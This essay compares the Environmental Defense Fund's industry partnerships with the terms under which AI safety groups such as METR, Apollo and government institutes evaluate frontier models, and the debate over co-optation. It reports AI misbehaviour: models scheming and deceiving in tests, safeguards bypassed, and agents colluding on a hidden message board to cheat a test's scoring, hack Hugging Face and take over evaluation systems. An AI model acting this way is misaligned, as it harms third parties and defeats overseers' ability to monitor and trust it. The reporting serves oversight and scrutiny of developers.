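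EDF then paid for more studies, which suggests that the industry hadn't bought its opinion. Many of these studies used aircraft and roadside sensors that didn't depend on a company's permission. In 2018 EDF scientists and their colleagues combined the results in *Science* and estimated that the whole American supply chain was leaking 2.3% of the gas it produced, about 60% more than the EPA's figure. Much of the excess came from a small number of very large leaks, which a scheduled inspection could easily miss. The independent measurements showed the researchers how much was missing from the detailed equipment data they had gathered with companies' permission.

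The research contributed to binding rules. In 2014 Colorado became the first state to regulate methane from oil and gas directly, after EDF had worked out a proposal with three large producers. The EPA set national limits for new wells in 2016. Donald Trump's first administration removed them in 2020, Congress restored them in 2021, and in December 2023 the EPA extended regulation to the hundreds of thousands of wells already in use. Presidents Obama and Biden wanted such rules anyway, and other groups were suing to get them, so EDF doesn't deserve all the credit. But its figures made the size of the problem hard to dispute. Shell, BP and ExxonMobil even asked the first Trump administration to keep regulating methane, but, as in USCAP, the companies were on both sides, because their trade association supported the rollback.

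### What survived in 2025 and 2026

Trump's return to office in January 2025 showed how much these commitments depended on politics. By the time he was inaugurated, the six largest American banks had left an international alliance for cutting the emissions that banks finance, and the alliance closed that October. Companies were quicker to drop promises that would soon cost them money than distant ones, which cost little to keep. BP, once a member of USCAP, kept its aim of net zero emissions by 2050, but in February 2025 it raised its planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut its budget for cleaner energy by more than $5 billion.

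Business lobbies also turned against existing rules. After the EPA proposed in June 2025 to repeal its limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers supported the repeal, according to InfluenceMap's *Policy Overview*. Duke Energy, which had helped to found USCAP, was listed as a member of another industry group that submitted comments in favor of repeal, though membership doesn't prove that Duke agreed with everything in them.

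The methane rules fared somewhat better than the promises, but still not well. Congress created a fee on methane leaks in 2022, then in July 2025 postponed it until 2034. The same month, the EPA gave companies up to 18 more months to meet several requirements of the 2023 rule. Delaying the rule was easier than abolishing it, because abolishing it would take a new rulemaking that opponents could challenge in court.

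EDF also lost its best means of checking on companies without their help. MethaneSAT, the $88 million satellite it had launched in March 2024 to measure leaks, stopped responding on 20 June 2025. EDF was left with about 15 months of data, and the federal government had little interest in collecting more at the time.

With few allies in Washington, EDF returned to the methods of its early years. The Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* reported EDF's complaint that the EPA had allowed the public only 51 days and one online hearing to comment on the power plant repeal. EDF also joined other groups in suing over the methane delay. In August 2025, EDF and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued the government for secretly convening a panel of climate sceptics to write a report. A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees.

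EDF had never stopped suing, so this was a change of emphasis. The most important case began in February 2026, when the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and EDF and many other groups sued to restore it. The finding is the legal basis for most federal climate rules. It followed from the Supreme Court decision that had made USCAP's companies eager for a deal in 2007, and without the finding those companies would have much less reason to negotiate again.

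## What AI safety organizations get from frontier developers, and on what terms

EDF did not pay McDonald's or take money from it. In AI safety, the first big access deal began with a payment to the developer. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory little more than a year old. In most of the later deals that have been described publicly, outside researchers test a developer's models or study its internal data for no fee. The developer decides how much they can see and often how much they can publish.

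### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support. In return, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money paid for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence events far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

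The two organizations were already close. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant, and OpenAI staff reviewed the announcement before publication.

Open Philanthropy sensibly chose to judge the partnership by whether it had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but there is little public evidence on that. One commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" but that it is hard to establish what difference any director made. According to an account in the same thread, OpenAI's Sam Altman offered the seat as a friendly invitation, not in exchange for the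 grant. If that is right, Open Philanthropy might have got the seat for much less money.

The seat gave Open Philanthropy real influence for a while. When Elon Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed only four directors, including Karnofsky. But Open Philanthropy's money mattered little after 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, more than 30 times the grant. Dario and Daniela Amodei then left to found Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky, who was by then married to Daniela, gave up his seat in 2021. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

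On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner was among the directors who lost their seats.

The crisis is an imperfect test of the 2017 strategy because the grant had ended, Toner did not represent Open Philanthropy, and the directors' complaint was about Altman's honesty rather than a particular dangerous model. Still, a board seat is the strongest form of access any safety organization has had. EDF could only advise McDonald's, while OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman. They removed him but could not make it last, because the staff and the main investor could take the company's work elsewhere.

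### How METR's terms changed

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR became independent in December 2023.

METR got very little from its first tests of new models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in early 2023. It later asked people to stop calling them audits. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explained that METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies, and that nobody had formally expected the results to affect the release. OpenAI let METR try several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which was better at solving problems. METR also could not fine-tune the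 model, or train it further. Without fine-tuning, a tester may miss abilities that someone else could bring out later.

In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, although many people in AI safety assumed it had a standing arrangement with the companies.

By August 2025 METR was testing OpenAI's GPT-5 before release and publishing its own report, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Sato, a METR researcher, said the published version left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of these omissions affected the conclusions.

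METR then ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one that was hard to shut down.

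The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have left partway through without the public hearing of it. METR acknowledges that, because of its relationship with the companies, it avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because customers and lawmakers would want to know which company is the most careless.

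METR takes no money from AI companies. It lists foundations, individual donors, the British government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office among its sources of funding. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. This policy is stricter than EDF's, which allowed grants from the Walton family. METR does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models. It could probably pay for some of this, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But it can't buy access to unreleased models, so it depends on the developers to grant it.

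The companies released GPT-4, Claude and GPT-5 after METR tested them. METR's findings may have more effect on the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents, because a company can act on those findings without delaying a product. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and, with a researcher from another organization, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses in both.

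### Apollo Research and the government institutes

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether models will deceive people to achieve a goal. Its results usually appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, so the developer chooses how to present them. Apollo also publishes its own, longer papers. Open Philanthropy was one of its early funders. Developers do not state in the system cards whether they pay for the tests.

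In 2024 Apollo tested o1, an OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. Apollo did not see all of that reasoning. It found that the model was capable of simple scheming, and OpenAI released the model.

Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 is the clearest case of an outside evaluator telling a developer not to release a model. Apollo tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic against deploying that version publicly or internally. Anthropic published the advice in its system card. It had found related problems itself, and it released a later version after its own staff judged that further training had largely fixed them and that the model was good enough.

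Safety organizations often have little time to test a model. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the model's release in early February 2026. The model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed many more experiments to learn much.

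Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs a developer's money. But the companies took part voluntarily, and neither institute could stop a release under these agreements.

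In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of its safeguards. They found that known methods of getting around the safeguards worked in most cases. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later, on 19 November. They published their report on OpenAI's o1 about two weeks after that model's release. In both cases, the developer could use the results before release, weeks before the public could read them.

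The institutes have a better record of getting specific faults fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute, which had access to non-public details of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and some led to changes. This is OpenAI's own account, but the faults were specific enough that inventing the repairs would have been risky.

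### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, to examine what the agents had done. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

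Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR carried out the work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, with the chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They took no payment, but OpenAI covered the cost of running its models to analyse the material, which METR put at roughly $400,000.

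The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. They only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. An unreleased internal model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

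OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made edits in response (METR, 2026). These powers may not have mattered much, because METR had secured the right to describe the terms and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the text noted.

The agreed scope limited the investigators more. Almost all the data came from 7–13 July, dates that OpenAI had chosen. The agents had been using such message boards during training since May, and they went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out that nobody independent has examined the events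 of 19 July, when agents took over some of OpenAI's evaluation systems. The agreement also excluded the question of whether OpenAI was negligent, so the report contains little about it.

The three investigators also could not read so many long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR wrote that it could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis, a risk EDF did not face when it worked with McDonald's. The team could not question the internal model either, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

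### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better access for its other big project of 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone can test them. The staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR again took no fee but used free access to the models, mostly for data analysis.

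In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold shares in the firm they examine or depend on it. It also named two other evaluators working with the company, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a business group that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models, so its independence is harder to judge than METR's.

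METR's central finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptic with only these numbers could fairly believe the acceleration was modest.

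METR had seen more evidence than these numbers, but it couldn't publish most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

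Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to mean that the redacted material made a stronger case. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He thought the report was worth the redactions, though he regretted losing the analysis of possible bottlenecks and wanted Congress to obtain the full version. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from that evidence.

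Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to speed it up. But the information is also commercially valuable. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic withheld it for the stated reason, for commercial reasons or for both, and METR did not try to find out.

On the same day, METR published a criticism of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what METR read in the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true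 figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

Nothing in the public version was false, but readers would hardly have guessed from it how close the estimate was, and only someone with both versions could point this out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized the same section of Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

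Five days after the November reviews, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. In METR's record, this is the closest a finding has come to changing a developer's official position. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but Anthropic attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. METR had suggested that the July models might already have qualified.

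The terms still depend on the individual contract. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another METR review, came out on 20 October, after the announcement of employee-like access but under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto it entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the conclusions did not change.

### Researchers on the payroll, and the industry's own forum

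Developers employ many of the people who work on AI safety. These employees see more than any outside evaluator and can change a model while it is being built, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Opus 4. They also receive salaries and often shares from the company whose products they judge, and they need its permission to publish.

OpenAI's "superalignment" team shows how weak a promise to such researchers can be. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

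The same month, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. The practice gave the people who knew most about OpenAI's safety work a financial reason not to discuss it. OpenAI gave it up after the report.

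Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information with each other about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The forum and several philanthropic donors also started a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

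The Frontier Model Forum helps competitors share warnings about flaws that affect several companies, which is useful and might not happen without a forum. But it is a trade association, funded and run by its members. Environmental groups shared control of the shale gas centre that EDF helped to found in Pittsburgh, while safety organizations have no such role in the Forum. The Forum's fund is also small compared with the $71 million that METR alone raised in half a year.

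### The terms beside EDF's

| Arrangement | Payment | Use of name | Right to publish | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF and McDonald's, 1990 | None | McDonald's could not use EDF's name in promotion | No joint report promised; EDF could leave and object publicly | None |
| Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million to OpenAI | OpenAI listed Karnofsky as a director | OpenAI's staff reviewed the grant announcement | None, but Karnofsky had a vote on the board |
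| Apollo and developers, 2024–26 | Not stated in system cards | Developers name Apollo in system cards | Developers summarize the results; Apollo also publishes papers | None announced |
| British and American institutes, 2024–25 | Taxpayers | Developers name them in system cards | Institutes publish their own reports | None |
| METR and OpenAI, August 2026 | No fee; free use of models | OpenAI drew on the work in its own report | OpenAI could redact; METR could describe the terms | None announced |
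| METR and Anthropic, November 2026 | No fee; free use of models | Anthropic publicized METR's access | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had | None announced |

EDF's terms gave McDonald's no stronger duty to act than METR's give developers. McDonald's gave up its foam boxes because of outside pressure and Krupp's threat to object publicly. METR can make a similar threat only if its contract lets it publish a negative verdict, so the change from secrecy in 2023 to a right to disclose redactions in 2026 is a gain.

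The AI agreements have no obvious counterpart to the ban on using EDF's name in promotion. McDonald's could not advertise EDF's work in its kitchens before EDF had judged the results. Anthropic announced METR's access three weeks before METR published its main findings, and the announcement could make Anthropic look more open regardless of what METR later wrote.

Publishing everything may also be riskier in AI safety than in environmental partnerships. EDF wanted Burger King to copy the McDonald's waste plan, so publishing all 42 initiatives served the environment as well as EDF's reputation. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to stop other developers from copying what it described. If such copying would be dangerous, even a fully independent evaluator would have to withhold some of its best evidence from the public, and someone other than the developer would have to decide how much.

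## The dispute over co-optation in AI safety

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). EDF and McDonald's had no such personal ties. When people in AI safety argue about cooperating with the companies, they are often arguing about friends and former colleagues. The dispute became a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026.

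### The case for staying friendly

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander compared AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties. Readers often asked him why AI safety supporters didn't fight AI companies the way environmentalists fight oil companies, and he answered that this would hurt the wrong companies.

A shaming campaign does the most harm to companies that care what safety advocates think of them. Alexander thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies that cared less, such as Facebook, or to China. Using made-up dates, he asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in 2040 or for Facebook to build it in 2044. Four more years of safety research might not make up for a less careful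 builder, though he conceded that thirty more years might.

Hostility would also hurt the safety groups. The companies employed safety researchers and let them work on the latest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or mildly sympathetic, and Alexander feared they would come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might agree to temporary measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results.

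Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argues in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) that trying to persuade AI companies can help a person's judgement. He spends much of his time trying to get company staff to adopt cheap safety measures. They know the subject well enough to notice when he bluffs, and he expects to change his mind when he talks to them. People who campaign for drastic restrictions mostly address politicians and the public, who can't check the details and whose attention is hard to get. Shlegeris thinks this makes campaigners careless. He agrees that moderates can become too friendly with the companies, and thinks working inside one puts a person's judgement at greater risk than advising it from outside.

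Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, replied that moderates tend to believe whatever sounds reasonable to other moderates. His example was a 2020 Open Philanthropy forecast that put the most likely time for transformative AI at around 2050. That looks late now, but it doesn't follow that contact with companies caused the mistake. Other commenters pointed out that someone can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate methods.

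Shlegeris is probably right about technical questions. An engineer at an AI developer will quickly find the flaw in a proposal for monitoring AI agents. That engineer is much less likely to challenge the assumption that the company should keep building more powerful models, because anyone who firmly rejected it would probably have left.

### The case against trusting the companies

Felix de Simone worked in environmental policy before he became an organizer at PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. He told Transformer, for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that climate campaigning had taught him that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative". He said that Exxon had lied about the effects of fossil fuels, and that some people in AI safety still divide developers into good and bad, although all of them are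 in the same dangerous race.

The comparison with Exxon fits Anthropic badly because Exxon denied the danger of its product, while Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. Critics instead accuse Anthropic of using its honesty about the danger to win trust, staff and money for building the technology it warns about. They call this safetywashing, which means presenting a company or its work as making AI safer when it does little to reduce the danger.

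Safetywashing can involve good work, as when a company uses an evaluator's honest tests and a safety team's real fixes to look responsible while it speeds up AI development. This image may also attract idealistic engineers who would not have joined an ordinary technology company. One critic complained that 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, was recommending jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that had little to do with safety. The charity removed one software engineering job from its list and changed little else.

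Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, said in a survey of safety experts that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes his remark, which is notable because METR depends on AI developers for access.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, weakening its safety pledges, and using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. Other signatories included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Bill McKibben, a co-founder of 350.org. *Pünktlich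 zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November.

The signatories included people from outside the AI safety movement. Constantin noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) that one was Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and wants AI to develop faster. The statement also accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", so both people who wanted much stricter rules and people who wanted hardly any could sign it.

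Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic answered that it was trying to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed, which would make its rivals compete on safety.

There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's safety promises. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies like the one Anthropic introduced in 2023, which set out when a company should add safeguards or slow down. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and Anthropic had weakened its pledge by the middle of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. If rivals follow Anthropic's lead, they may weaken their own promises too.

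### How Alexander's premises have fared

Alexander was right that cooperation would bring access. METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal data in 2026 than any outside group had seen in 2022. He was less accurate in saying that the companies funded safety work well, since OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but the team struggled to get it.

He also hoped that friendly companies might agree to slow down. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. The chief executives of frontier developers then called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That was more than most campaigners could have expected in 2022. But a company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up little until the others agree. Two months later, Anthropic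 raised $81 billion from investors who expected it to keep growing.

The premise about shame has held up worst. Alexander saw a company's sensitivity to criticism as a reason to spare it, but criticism works because of that sensitivity. OpenAI stopped threatening to take away departing employees' shares after Vox exposed the practice. A company that had never claimed to care about safety would have had less reason to give in. According to The Next Web's timeline, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model in the same six months that it weakened its pledge, so a good reputation seems to have restrained it in some decisions but not others.

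It is harder to say whether hostility would alienate AI researchers. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and protested outside its offices with more than 100 other people on the day of the flotation, but his resignation doesn't show what thousands of other researchers think. Anthropic responded to it by saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

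Alexander's argument about the race is still his best, but nobody has tested it. A test would require a campaign that slowed one leading developer for a long time while its rivals carried on.

### Pressure from outside

Jamie Harris, who has studied the history of social movements, proposed in 2023 that AI safety should copy animal welfare campaigns. Animal advocates had won about 3,000 company policies in ten years. Of the companies that had promised to stop using eggs from caged hens by the end of 2022, 88% had done so. Some groups advised the food companies politely, and others threatened them with protests and bad publicity.

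Harris thought AI safety had expert researchers at one end and protesters at the other, but lacked groups with permanent staff who would press one company for one specific change. Such groups would start with friendly meetings and turn to public pressure if the company refused. PauseAI did something similar in 2025 when it accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments on testing. The campaign made national headlines in Britain.

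A former campaigner at The Humane League, an animal welfare group, doubted that such campaigns would work on AI companies. In his experience, a company gives in when fighting the campaign would cost at least as much as the concession. Buying different eggs has a small, predictable cost, but falling behind in AI could cost a company far more. He recalled that Google had declared an emergency merely because Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine.

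Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If its managers thought a six-month pause would reduce that value by just 1%, they would expect agreeing to cost the company $15 billion. A campaign with a 10% chance of hurting the company would have to threaten $150 billion in damage to make the pause worthwhile. The furniture chain in the earlier example needed to expect a loss of only a few million dollars. A hundred protesters can't threaten damage close to $150 billion, but they might help bring about a law that does.

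Some requests would put developers at much less of a disadvantage. A company could let an evaluator publish negative findings, or give it a month with a new model instead of two weeks, without falling far behind. Pressure seems more likely to win better terms for evaluators than a pause, at least while campaigners rely on companies to agree voluntarily.

Campaigners also need to know exactly what to ask for. The former Humane League campaigner warned that companies like to make vague promises. Animal groups avoided this by asking companies to accept whatever standard an independent certifier later approved, and he thought AI safety needed a certifier that both sides trusted.

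The research group Social Change Lab argued for a broader movement in a 2025 report. The report, as quoted in Transformer, concluded that most AI safety advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, said the climate movement had succeeded with a mixture of tactics because its members agreed on the goal of limiting warming. She wasn't sure that Hollywood writers, opponents of data centres and people worried about superintelligence could agree on a goal.

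*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, makes a similar argument. Heatwaves and floods didn't produce strong climate policies by themselves, and the essay predicts that AI accidents won't either unless a movement keeps up the pressure. It also lists some differences between the two problems. Campaigners have fewer targets in AI because only a handful of companies build frontier systems, while billions of people burn fossil fuels. But they also have to contend with claims that AI will cure cancer, which nobody made about oil.

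Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) that building a mass movement would be a mistake. His first reason is that such a movement would be hard to keep focused on AI safety. Few people will march about the technical details of losing control of AI, so organizers would have to recruit people who are worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, and those concerns would probably take over.

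Which demands are useful also changes quickly. Leicht argues that if a movement had formed around a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations for training a model, its demand would already be unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal, but a movement's members may see that as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling.

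Leicht's other objection concerns the radical flank effect. He accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as separate. But he argues that if the same donors fund both, opponents can easily link them and the experts lose credibility. Politicians might also dismiss real public worry about AI as something wealthy donors organized. He would prefer small groups that speak for particular people, such as artists or young people.

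Events in 2026 gave him some support. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man the police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", and it doesn't allow its members to break the law. Moderate groups were already nervous about such links. The Center for AI Safety had parted with John Sherman, its new head of public engagement, after about two weeks, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

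Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First made the best reply to Leicht, telling Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case and that the groups that take part will shape them. If he is right, safety groups that stay out of mass politics won't keep the debate among experts and will have less say in it. The protests are still small, though. One outside Anthropic in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

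### Who pays the safety groups

EDF's critics worried about one family's foundation, while in AI safety, two of the largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn's grant-making fund gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, much of it to groups working on the dangers of AI.

In response to the charge that he helped start the race, Tallinn said that Anthropic would have raised as much money without him, perhaps on better terms, though investors who cared about safety may have helped it recruit. He also admitted that it is hard to know whether his money has done more good than harm. His claim about fundraising is plausible, given how much other investors have put in since, but it has no bearing on whether the groups he funds can judge Anthropic fairly.

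Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, made the crudest version of that charge. He alleged that Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and his wife set up, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, and that the groups it funds, including METR, couldn't afford a fall in the stock's price. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

METR takes no money from developers and refuses donations from their staff, so the remark about the payroll is wrong. The argument about the share price is also weaker than it sounds, because a donor's feelings about the company matter much more than the donor's shares. Suppose a safety group gets $10 million a year from a foundation that owns only Anthropic stock and always gives away the same fraction of its wealth. If the group publishes a report that lowers the share price by 1%, its grant falls by $100,000, but if the report offends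 the foundation's owners and they stop giving, the group loses the whole $10 million.

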